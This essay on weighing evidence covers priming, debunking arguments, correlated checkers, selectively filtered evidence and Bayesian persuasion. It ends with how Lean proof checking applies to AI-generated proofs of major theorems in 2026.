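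Vavova puts the chance that you were primed at 50%, but being convinced may itself be a sign of priming. Suppose 100 people see good data and 100 see bad data, and half of each group is primed. If primed people are convinced by either kind of data and unprimed people only by good data, then 150 people are convinced, and 100 of them were primed. If you are convinced, you should therefore think it 67% likely that you were primed. Your confidence that the data are good should also be 67%, because 100 of the 150 saw good data.

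Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason to think" they are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments for it. She rejects a stricter principle, on which people should revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to think they are *not* mistaken. They would then have to revise nearly every belief, since nobody can show independently that they aren't a brain in a vat. Her own principle requires revision only when there is some sign that error is likely, not just possible.

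She thinks that Cohen probably did have such a sign. He considered the two universities equally good places to learn philosophy, and studying at Oxford didn't change his mind. If there is a fact about whether the distinction is sound, one group of students was wrong, and he had no independent reason to think it was the Harvard group. He would have had such a reason if, for example, Quine was very charismatic and his Oxford counterpart A. J. Ayer was a bore. In the example with numbers, if Harvard students would have sided with Quine whatever the truth, their verdict has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the Oxford student can stay at 65%.

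Schoenfield (2014) argues in *Permission to Believe* that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one rational response, in which case some worries about the influence of schools and communities disappear. According to Vavova, though, Schoenfield doesn't think this removes the worry for Cohen, because his training may have led him to reason in ways that break his own standards. Learning that both universities' students were rational would also be little comfort if one group was still wrong.

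### When every standard is in doubt

Cohen's argument relies on a principle about good reasons that he might not have accepted if he had trained somewhere else. Srinivasan's reply to the critic of feminism had the same form. A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by giving an unflattering account of where it came from. In a 2015 paper, Srinivasan generalises her reply and argues that such arguments always defeat themselves, as Egeland (2022) reports in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*.

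The charge works well against sweeping principles, such as the principle that we should give up every belief we wouldn't have held with a different education. But it seems too strong when applied to all debunking arguments. The warning about pet therapy depends on the experimenters' records of who saw which video, and the subliminal messages give nobody a reason to doubt those records.

A debunking argument that casts doubt on itself can still leave some doubt about its target. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a belief and would drop to 50% if she were certain that a debunking principle was right. If she thinks the principle is as likely to be right as wrong, a rough average of the two figures is 70%.

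Vavova imagines an extreme version of Cohen, whose beliefs all rest on the analytic-synthetic distinction. To judge independently whether he is mistaken about it, he would have to set aside everything he believes, leaving him nothing to judge with. Her principle doesn't require him to revise his view of the distinction, but the stricter one does.

Bayes' theorem has the same limit, because a person who has suspended every opinion has no starting odds or likelihood ratios to put into it. Testing our standards by those same standards doesn't help, just as measuring a shrunken ruler against itself can't show that it has shrunk.

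This is awkward for Vavova's principle, because the more thoroughly a community has shaped its members' thinking, the less independent ground they have for doubting it, and so the less the principle requires them to revise. If a cult controlled all its members' beliefs, the principle would give them no reason to revise any. Vavova says her principle doesn't cover error on that scale and doesn't imply that there is nothing to worry about. That defence is fair, but it leaves the cult's members without advice.

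People can usually check a particular belief by relying on other beliefs, though they can't check all their beliefs at once this way. The Oxford and Harvard students in Cohen's example could agree on what Quine had written, on most of logic, and on how easily students pick up their teachers' opinions. Cohen's worry itself came from facts that both sides accepted.

### Two checkers from one school

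Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and a checker who catches 70% of flaws finds none. If sound arguments always pass, the argument is now 77% likely to be sound. A colleague who also catches 70% of flaws then checks it and finds none. How much this second check raises the probability depends on whether the two checkers tend to miss the same flaws.

| Who has passed the argument | Share of flaws that would get through | Chance that it is sound |
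|---|---|---|
| One checker | 30% | 77% |
| Two checkers with unrelated misses | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% | 92% |
| Two checkers, where the colleague catches only a fifth of what the other missed | 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% | 81% |

The colleague catches 70 of 100 flaws in both cases. In the last row, those 70 consist of 64 of the 70 flaws that the other checker caught and 6 of the 30 that the other missed. To find the overlap, we have to compare which flaws each checker caught, as well as how many.

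Adding more checkers with the same training may not help. Suppose their misses overlap because 23 of every 100 flaws are invisible to anyone with that training, and each checker has a 91% chance of catching any of the others. Each checker then catches about 70% of all flaws, and two checkers both miss about 24%. A thousand would still miss the 23%, so even if they all approved the argument, it would be at most about 81% likely to be sound. Approval from five checkers with the same 70% catch rate but unrelated misses would make it 99.8% likely.

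If such a blind spot explains the divide over Quine, it matters little how many Oxford philosophers have examined his arguments and found them unconvincing, because their agreement is mostly evidence about what an Oxford training leads people to see.

### How small biases compound

One person's judgments can also share a source of error. Seth Herd, a former neuroscientist who now works on AI safety, describes one such source, confirmation bias, in *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026). Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour what we already believe. Herd thinks it affects which questions people ask, which evidence they look for, how they rate that evidence and what they remember. It also affects whom they trust, and those people have biases of their own.

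The effect at each stage can be modest. If each of eight stages inflates the odds of a belief by 12%, the odds grow by a factor of about 2.5, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 71%. The errors compound because they mostly favour the same belief. If they pointed in random directions, many would cancel out.

Herd bases his estimates partly on these studies:

- **Choosing evidence.** In a 2009 meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues, the odds of choosing material that agreed with one's view were 1.92 times the odds of choosing material that didn't.
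- **Rating evidence.** From a meta-analysis of political bias, Herd estimates that people typically rate congenial evidence 8–16% higher. Taber and Lodge (2006) found gaps of 30–40% among knowledgeable people with strong views, although they had told participants to be objective. These participants spent longer on arguments they disagreed with, mostly thinking of ways to run them down.
- **Remembering evidence.** People remember congenial arguments about 10% better in some studies. Others find no difference, or the reverse.

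He then multiplies eight factors, four for a person's own biases and four for those of the people they trust, and adjusts for biases that don't all point the same way. A belief that deserves 50% confidence gets 58% from a very careful thinker, 69% from one who is careful mainly about choosing evidence, 86% from a typical thinker, and 97% from a motivated person in an echo chamber.

These totals are much less certain than the studies. Herd calls his figures for the choice of questions pure guesses, and because he found little good evidence on social influence, he assumes that it roughly doubles each bias. His conversion of the studies' results into multipliers is also doubtful. He treats a preference of 1.9 to 1 for congenial articles as multiplying the odds of the belief by 1.9, but the effect depends on how strong the evidence in each article is. Suppose a reader picks four articles for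 her view and two against, when a fair sample would have had three of each. If each article has a likelihood ratio of 1.1, her choice inflates the odds by only 1.1², or 1.21. If each has a ratio of 3, it inflates them ninefold.

Some of what psychologists measure as bias may not be bias. Herd cites a proof by Little (2025) that, when researchers don't measure people's prior beliefs, a rational person with different priors could give the same answers as a biased one. Other experiments are harder to explain this way. Dawson and colleagues (2002) asked people to choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Normally, about 15% looked for counterexamples properly, but about 50% did so when the rule implied that they might die early or matched an unflattering stereotype about them. People who can find flaws in a conclusion they dislike may not look for them in one they like.

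Herd also warns against counting opinions twice. If a colleague agrees with an expert only because she trusts the expert, her opinion adds no more than the photocopied test result did. He recommends that people state their own reading of the evidence separately from the view they hold after allowing for others' opinions. Listeners can then combine the independent readings without counting anyone's twice, though people find it hard to know how much of their own reading came from others.

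### Ways to get a more independent check

Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, describes "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief gives people cause for concern but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that they still have a reason to do something about the concern, and an obvious option is to get a better check.

An outside reviewer can be more useful than a better-qualified insider. Suppose the first checker again catches 70% of flaws, and an outsider catches only 40% but doesn't share the insiders' blind spots. Together they miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18% of flaws, so an argument that passes both is 85% likely to be sound, compared with 81% after a second insider. The advantage disappears if the outsider can't follow the subject, or if insiders choose only outsiders who already think as they do. Reading outsiders' work helps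 less than having them check yours. Cohen read Quine carefully, but he still judged Quine's arguments as someone trained at Oxford.

In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together on a study or a review, so that each can object to what the other overlooks. Herd's example is a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who seemed to disagree about whether to trust experts' intuitions. They agreed that intuition is reliable when the environment is regular, the expert has practiced a lot, and feedback is quick and clear, as in chess but not stock-picking. Herd says that such work is rare, so we can't infer from this success how often collaborations between opponents work. Two psychologists may also share assumptions that people outside psychology would question. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, a philosopher's sense that an argument has gone wrong somewhere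 deserves limited trust, because no result comes in to correct it.

Predictions fixed in advance can supply the missing feedback. If one school's theory gives a result an 80% chance and the other's gives it 20%, then getting that result favours the first theory by four to one, whoever taught the person reading it. Both sides have to agree on the test beforehand, because people judge methods differently once they know the outcome. In a 2024 study that Herd cites, Celniker and Ditto found that people rated a study's methods much lower when its results conflicted with their politics than when they didn't know the results. Fixing predictions in advance would have done little for Cohen, since it is hard to think of an observation that Oxford philosophers would have expected and Harvard philosophers wouldn't.

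People can also look for a second argument that shares no premises with the first, as physicists did for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. But two separate arguments may depend on the same reader's judgment. Suppose each argument has a 50% chance of being sound, so there is a 75% chance that at least one is sound before anyone checks them. One reader, whose training is equally likely to let them catch every flaw or none, accepts both. The chance that at least one argument is sound rises only to 80%, because accepting both makes it more likely that the reader can't catch flaws. If two readers with unrelated training had each checked and accepted one argument, with the same uncertainty about each reader, the chance would have risen to 89%.

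## What an advocate's choice of evidence reveals

Even a checker who never misses a flaw can examine only what an argument includes. The hired arguer in Yudkowsky's story of the two boxes listed only real signs but left out those that favoured the other box. *Filtered evidence* is evidence that someone has selected before its audience sees it.

In *The Bottom Line*, Yudkowsky compares two people who write conclusions about which of two boxes holds a diamond. A curious inquirer examines the boxes and then writes down an 85% chance that it is in box B. Different signs would have led the inquirer to a different number, so the number is evidence about the diamond. The other person is an arguer who works for whichever box's owner pays him more. He would have written the same conclusion whatever the signs were, so it shows only which owner paid more.

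But the signs the advocate lists above his conclusion are real, and Yudkowsky considers how to weigh them in a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007). He imagines a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and the two are equally likely. He flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. He says the probability that the coin favours heads could now be almost anything, because it depends on how he chose which flips to report.

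### Three considerations out of ten

The same arithmetic applies to arguments. Suppose ten independent considerations bear on a claim, and each has a 2/3 chance of favouring the claim if the claim is true and a 1/3 chance if it is false. You start out undecided, read about three considerations that favour the claim, and confirm all three.

| How the three reached you | Likelihood ratio | Your confidence |
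|---|---|---|
| Someone drew three of the ten at random | 8 | 89% |
| An advocate shows three favourable ones whenever that many exist | 1.4 | 59% |
| An advocate shows every favourable one, and found only three | 1/16 | 6% |

In the first case, each of the three considerations doubles the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 8. In the second, you learn only that at least three of the ten are favourable. That happens 99.7% of the time if the claim is true and 70% of the time if it is false, so the odds are multiplied by only about 1.4. In the third, you can infer that the other seven are unfavourable. Three doublings and seven halvings leave the odds at a sixteenth of what they were, so the advocate's list of true points in favour is strong evidence against the claim.

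In the comments on *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky describes how a listener should respond to an arguer who will mention every favourable sign he has. The listener's confidence should rise with each point, then drop sharply when the arguer says "Therefore". If there are ten considerations, a listener who has just heard the fifth point should be 81% sure, because more may be coming. If the arguer then stops, the listener should return to 50%, because only five of the ten considerations were favourable.

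This is consistent with the rule that you can't expect evidence to move you in a particular direction on average, because the chance of a large drop balances the likely small rises. Another commenter had thought it broke that rule. The reason the arguer stops also matters. If lightning strikes him after his third point, his silence doesn't show that he had nothing left to say, so the listener should stay at 59%.

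### Why the host opened the door

The best-known puzzle about filtered evidence is the Monty Hall problem. On a game show, a car is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 3, which has no car behind it. Should you switch to door 2? Rosenthal (2005) compares several hosts in *Monty Hall, Monty Fall, Monty Crawl*, and Yudkowsky adds the one in the last row.

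| Why the host opened door 3 | Chance of winning if you stay | Chance if you switch |
|---|---|---|
| He always opens an unchosen door without the car, picking at random if he has two | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| He slipped on a banana peel and fell against it | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| He is tired, and opens door 2 unless the car is there | 0 | 1 |
| He opens a door only if you have picked the car | 1 | 0 |

In every row you see the same open door with no car behind it. Rosenthal finds the probabilities by comparing how likely the host would have been to show you this for each possible location of the car. In the first row, the host has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but opens it only half the time if the car is behind door 1. So the car is twice as likely to be behind door 2 as door 1.

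Statisticians treat hearing a fact as equivalent to learning that it is true only if the speaker was equally likely to report it in every situation in which it is true, a condition that Grünwald and Halpern explain in *Updating Probabilities*. The speaker's decision to mention the fact then adds no information beyond the fact itself. Someone who draws three considerations at random meets this condition, but an advocate doesn't. An advocate with only three favourable points is certain to present those three, while one with nine would probably have presented others.

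Grünwald and Halpern find that the condition doesn't hold very often. The remedy is to work out what the speaker would have said in each possible situation, but listeners often don't know the speaker's rule for choosing what to say. They may not even have thought about what else the speaker could have said until the speaker has spoken.

### A prosecutor who hides nothing

An advocate can also influence what evidence is produced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law requires him to report the full result of his investigation, but he chooses whom to question and which tests to run. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty, and she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

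1. With no investigation, she would acquit everyone. With a perfect one, she would convict 30 defendants in every 100.
2. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones.
3. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent.
4. An incriminated defendant is therefore 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

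The judge convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent. Nobody has lied to her, and she makes no mistake in her reasoning. She gains nothing from the investigation, because she reaches the right verdict in 70% of cases, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

The prosecutor gains so much from this partly because the judge's standard is low. If she had to be at least 90% sure to convict, he could get only about 3 innocent defendants convicted along with the 30 guilty ones.

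The judge also has to know how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she observes this, and Kamenica (2019) describes the whole theory as being about people who understand how their information is generated. Suppose a second judge wrongly believes that such investigations incriminate only one innocent person in ten. She would conclude from the same accurate report that the defendant is 81% likely to be guilty, when the right figure is 50%. Checking that the results are accurate would not correct her mistake, because the mistake is about the investigation's design, which is part of the report's origin.

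A prosecutor who must disclose everything he finds can still choose which tests to run. The US Supreme Court held in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must hand over material evidence that favours the accused, but a prosecutor can't hand over the result of a test he never ran. Kamenica and Gentzkow also mention tobacco companies, which can limit how precise their commissioned research on smoking is.

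### How a sceptical audience can force disclosure

If the evidence already exists, an audience may be able to get all of it by being suspicious. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are and can't lie, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six, a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" to get a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty. So the seller might as well state the exact number.

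In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them. At equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything that matters. Likewise, with the ten considerations, if readers know that an advocate had room for every favourable point, they put the probability at 6% after seeing three. An advocate with a fourth therefore has a strong reason to include it.

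These results depend on demanding conditions. The buyer must be able to verify what the seller says with almost no effort or expense, and must know that the seller is informed. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which few readers of a report or an essay could do.

*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* instead describes a seller who may have nothing to report, because his product tests sometimes come back inconclusive. If he learns that the product is bad, he keeps quiet, and buyers can't tell him apart from a seller who learned nothing. For example, suppose there are 100 sellers, half with good products, and their tests are inconclusive one time in five. Forty know that their products are good and say so, and 40 know that theirs are bad and stay silent. The other 20 have nothing to report, and 10 of them have good products. So a silent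 seller has a 17% chance of having a good product, and the 40 hiding bad news benefit from buyers' uncertainty.

Space limits protect advocates in a similar way. In a second version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a fixed number of facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer then assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one he reported. She learns something about the missing facts this way, but much less than she would by seeing them.

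The audience also has to be suspicious enough about what an advocate leaves out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, and how much they withheld depended on what they expected receivers to do. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld information. Readers of arguments seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what an author left out.

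Scepticism may still work when the advocate investigates in secret. In Escudé's model in *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (2026), the advocate has a limited ability to misreport, and a maximally sceptical receiver learns everything the advocate discovered. The receiver still doesn't learn what the advocate chose not to look for.

### Whether opponents fill the gaps

Courts use a different remedy, hearing from two advocates who want opposite verdicts. Yudkowsky describes the theory as being that two biased people are easier to find than one unbiased person. Each piece of evidence helps one side or the other, so somebody has a motive to present it. He thinks two clever arguers would be almost as good as one curious inquirer in the case of the boxes, but that many real questions have more than two sides and answers that neither advocate is looking for.

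Even with two sides, the advocates may cancel each other out. Suppose one shows you three considerations in favour of a claim and the other shows you three against it, with no room for more. You now know that at least three of the ten considerations point each way. This is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so you should go back to 50%. You learn something only if one side can't find three, which happens about 30% of the time. If the side arguing against the claim can't find three, the odds of the claim rise by a factor of 88. If neither side had a limit, you would see all ten considerations.

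The economists Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that a sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competition between advocates, since suspicion can be enough. For a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition isn't generally sufficient, although it can be if the advocates' interests are opposed enough.

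Competition can even reduce the amount of information revealed. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives an example in which two companies each sell a drug that has a 20% chance of working well for each patient. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the rest buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. Each company can let patients find out whether its drug would work for them, or withhold that information.

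| | Sales per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Both keep quiet | 25 each |
| One reveals, the other keeps quiet | 20 for the one that reveals, 40 for the other |
| Both reveal | 34 each |

Each company sells more by withholding its results, whatever its rival does, so patients learn nothing. If the companies colluded, both would reveal their results. The problem goes away if each company can also test its rival's drug, because each would then gain by publishing the other's results. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that, whatever their preferences, rivals never reveal less than they would by colluding if each can produce alone any information that all of them could produce together. Two lawyers with the same files come close to meeting this condition, but a company and a critic who can't access its data do not.

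According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, a 1999 paper by Dewatripont and Tirole showed that when gathering evidence takes money or effort, hiring two opposed advocates can be better than hiring one neutral investigator. But *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) finds that when disclosing evidence takes money or effort, an audience can end up worse off with more senders, because each may leave the work to the others. Proposals to have AI systems debate in front of a human judge face the same difficulties.

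### Signs that someone has selected the evidence

A one-sided list of evidence is suspicious if we would expect the evidence to be mixed. Suppose an author offers ten considerations as a fair sample and all ten favour the claim. Under the earlier assumptions, a fair sample would look like this only 1.7% of the time even if the claim were true. If just one author in twenty picks favourable points from a larger pool, an undecided reader who sees such a list should be 86% sure that its author did this. But for a claim like "the Earth is round", nearly all the evidence points one way. If each consideration had a 99% chance of favouring a true claim, 90% of fair lists would be unanimous.

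A reader can judge an author's choice of evidence better with a record of what the author could have shown. Major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. If a company registered ten trials of a drug and published three, a reader can see that seven are missing, though some may be unfinished. Few other kinds of argument have such a register. Without one, we can ask whether the author has ever published an unwelcome result, or whether the funder would have released the work if it had come out the other way.

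Opponents' arguments can also help show whether a theory has gaps. Yudkowsky writes that nobody can really trust the theory of natural selection until they have listened to creationists for five minutes. One commenter objected that creationists' bad arguments don't confirm evolution, and that a theory should be judged by its predictions. But the creationists' case helps a newcomer judge how much contrary evidence textbooks might have left out. If people with a strong motive to find such evidence have nothing better to offer, there probably isn't much. This is less reassuring when the opponents are few or have no access to the data.

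Readers often can't tell whether an author selected the evidence, and even moderate suspicion should lower their confidence considerably. If someone shows you three favourable considerations, and you initially thought that person was equally likely to be an advocate or to be drawing considerations at random, your confidence should be 64%. That is much closer to the 59% for a known advocate than to the 89% for a random draw, because advocates produce three favourable points far more often than random draws do, so seeing three is a sign that you are dealing with an advocate.

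Yudkowsky warns against using this as an excuse to ignore any argument you dislike. He argues that people who are annoyed by an argument usually know the subject and have already heard their own side's best points, so they have no reason to suppose the advocate is hiding more evidence in their favour. He is right about readers who have already seen the other seven considerations, for whom the advocate's three multiply the odds by the full 8. But an annoyed reader who took their opinion from a single article on the other side may still be missing evidence, because whoever wrote that article was also choosing what to show them.

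## Computer-checked proofs and the cost of checking

Advocates can mislead people by leaving out evidence, but this doesn't work with a valid proof, because no unmentioned fact can make a theorem false if it follows from the axioms. A reader only has to worry about bad steps. Until recently, finding a bad step in a long proof could take experts years. They couldn't spend that long on every stranger's proof, so they used what they knew about authors to decide what to read.

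### Deciding what to read

In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks how to decide, in ten minutes or less, whether a supposed solution to a famous problem is worth reading. He accepts that the author's identity "plays some role", and would give more attention to a result from Alexander Razborov, a leading figure in the field, than to the same result from a made-up author, Roofus McLoofus. But he worries about elitism, so he bases all ten signs on the text of the paper.

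Some of the signs are still mainly evidence about the author. The first is that the authors didn't use TeX, the standard typesetting software for mathematics. He says this sign catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs. Typesetting has no effect on whether a proof holds, but nearly everyone who knows the field uses TeX. Other signs concern the merits, such as a method that would also "prove" something false or that conflicts with a known impossibility result.

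Such shortcuts are reasonable because the starting odds are poor. An article on experimentalmath.info gives a big result from an unlikely source at best a 5% chance of being correct, before anyone reads it. By the earlier formula for imperfect checks, a reader who would catch half of all flaws and finds none should raise that to about 10%. One who would catch 99% should raise it to 84%. To be 99% sure, the reader would have to miss fewer than one flaw in 1,880.

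In 2017 Norbert Blum, a computer scientist in Bonn, announced a solution to the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Slashdot's *Mathematicians Race To Debunk German Man* reports that Aaronson said he would bet $200,000 that the proof wouldn't hold up. Blum withdrew the proof within weeks.

Sometimes even willing experts can't check a whole proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The proof relied on huge computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check everything. The *Annals of Mathematics* published it in 2005. Hales wanted more than 99% certainty, so he led a project that had a computer check every step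 by 2014. Hales (2026) reports in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the project took about 20 human work-years.

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows what can happen without a computer check. The conjecture is roughly that when a + b = c for whole numbers with no common factor, c is rarely much larger than the product of the different primes that divide the three numbers. Shinichi Mochizuki, a number theorist in Kyoto with an excellent record, posted a proof of more than 500 pages in 2012. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in 2018 and concluded that one crucial step doesn't follow. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood his theory. A journal he edits published the proof in 2021, though he took no part in the decision. At the end of 2025, most specialists outside his circle still didn't accept it, and Mochizuki was recommending a computer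 check.

Outstanding mathematicians disagree about Mochizuki's proof, so their reputations hardly help people who can't follow it. A computer can settle whether a step follows, though more easily in his favour than against him. A complete formal proof would end the argument, whereas a failed attempt might only mean that the people formalising it had missed one of his ideas.

### How a proof assistant works

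A *proof assistant* is software that checks a proof written in a formal language, down to the basic rules of logic. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. The Ferdinand puzzle from Christensen's drugged coffee example illustrates this kind of checking. Its premises are that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull.

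1. Suppose that Ferdinand is a bull.
2. All bulls are fierce, so he is fierce.
3. He is therefore a fierce bull.
4. This contradicts the second premise, so he isn't a bull.

Each line uses one rule. Line 2 applies a general statement to a single case, line 3 joins two statements, and line 4 rejects an assumption that led to a contradiction. In Lean, a proof that all bulls are fierce works like a function that takes an animal and a proof that the animal is a bull, and returns a proof that the animal is fierce. Checking a step then means checking that each function received the right kind of input, much as a programming language gives an error when a program tries to multiply a number by a word.

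A small program called the *kernel* does this checking. People and AI systems rarely write out every elementary step. They write instructions that other software turns into steps, and they reuse results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Mistakes in the instructions don't matter, because the kernel checks the resulting steps. It applies the same rules whether the author is Razborov, McLoofus or a student who has drunk the coffee. This kind of check comes closer than any human reading to meeting the condition that the reader's assessment must match the argument's actual quality.

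AI has also made translating proofs into formal language much faster. Hales reports that Anthropic's AI formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of Lean, whereas his own formalisation took 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines. Some mathematicians now wait for the check before announcing a result. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) mentions one who held back a result because Lean hadn't yet verified it.

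### The AI proofs of late 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture among hundreds of other results. The conjecture is about systems of equations of the form x − y = b, where only remainders on division by some prime p count. According to the abstract in Aaronson (2026), *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, it says that even if some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding values that satisfy just 1% is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

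Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. On the first night she texted him that the proof "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". The proof's citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier work without explaining how it got around known impossibility results. By Aaronson's own warning signs, a busy reader should have thrown it away. But it came with a Lean proof, so people had good reason to believe the theorem before any human understood why it was true. Moshkovitz studied it for weeks with colleagues and an AI model, and was giving lectures on it by the end of October.

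A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed on 20 November. The hypothesis is, in effect, that the number of primes up to n stays within about √n of what we would expect if each number x were prime with probability 1/ln(x). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude models and released 17 million lines of Lean with no readable paper. On the same day, another mathematician posted a 940-page human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Leo Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours. Anyone who trusted the human proof over the AI one because of its origin would have picked the wrong one.

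Three days later Anthropic, and then OpenAI, proved that VP ≠ VNP. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square grid. For a grid with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger grids work similarly. There are fast methods for the determinant, but under the theorem no method using only addition and multiplication computes the permanent of an n × n grid in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of n. Lance Fortnow (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, calls it the year's most important result in computational complexity, at least for now.

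These theorems are no less likely to be true because an AI wrote the proofs. OpenAI's model solved about one in ten of the roughly 4,000 problems the company tried it on. That rate helps predict whether its next attempt will succeed, but it has no bearing on the truth of a statement that provably follows from the axioms.

Origins still influenced which proofs got attention. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that almost all such claims are wrong, but that this one had a serious number theorist behind it and Lean code that a computer could check. Either is a reason to spend a day of computing time on the proof, though after the check it could be judged on the code alone.

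A certificate doesn't settle what a theorem suggests about other questions. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the new theorem, VP ≠ VNP, raised his confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.3. Fortnow explains that the theorem neither implies P ≠ NP nor supplies a technique that could prove it. Readers still have to rely on people like Aaronson and Fortnow to know how encouraging the result is.

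Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observes that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one have been retracted. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. About 45% of the papers in OpenAI's October release came with Lean code, and the three that OpenAI had retracted by mid-November did not. If retractions had nothing to do with Lean, there would still be about a one in six chance that all three lacked Lean code. A sign error led to all three retractions, so they may count as a single case. The way Lean's kernel works is a better reason to trust the certificates.

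### What people still have to check

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard explained what to ask when somebody says a computer has checked a proof. His post, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), starts with whether the formal statement means the same as the informal one. He gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This version looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

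People would notice a mistake like that one, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the statement can still be proved and the mistake can go unnoticed. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the gap between a formal statement and what its author meant *specification risk*, and leave it to humans to manage.

Sometimes the gap between what was checked and what the paper claims is easy to see. OpenAI's paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, came with Lean code for one of its corollaries but not for the conjecture. Of 290 theorems in the release with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't even state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean code was attached could easily assume it covered the main result.

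In other cases hardly anyone can read the statement. The company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who has checked them all carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If a definition left a group off the list, the statement would be false and couldn't be proved. The proof is weaker evidence that the definitions don't let too many groups onto the list, because a looser list is easier to prove complete.

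The Riemann proof avoided most of this trouble because Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Volunteers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Readers therefore didn't have to trust his or Claude's description of what they had proved.

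The axioms need checking next. Anybody can prove a theorem by assuming it, so Lean has a command that lists every axiom a proof depends on. Most proofs use the same three, one of which says that we can always pick a member from a non-empty collection. A mathematician who rejects that axiom can agree that a proof is valid and still not accept the theorem. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a list with a fourth axiom, which lets Lean accept the output of a compiled program, so anyone who relies on such a proof also has to trust the compiler.

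The kernel is also a computer program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after another researcher reported the bug, according to the account skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

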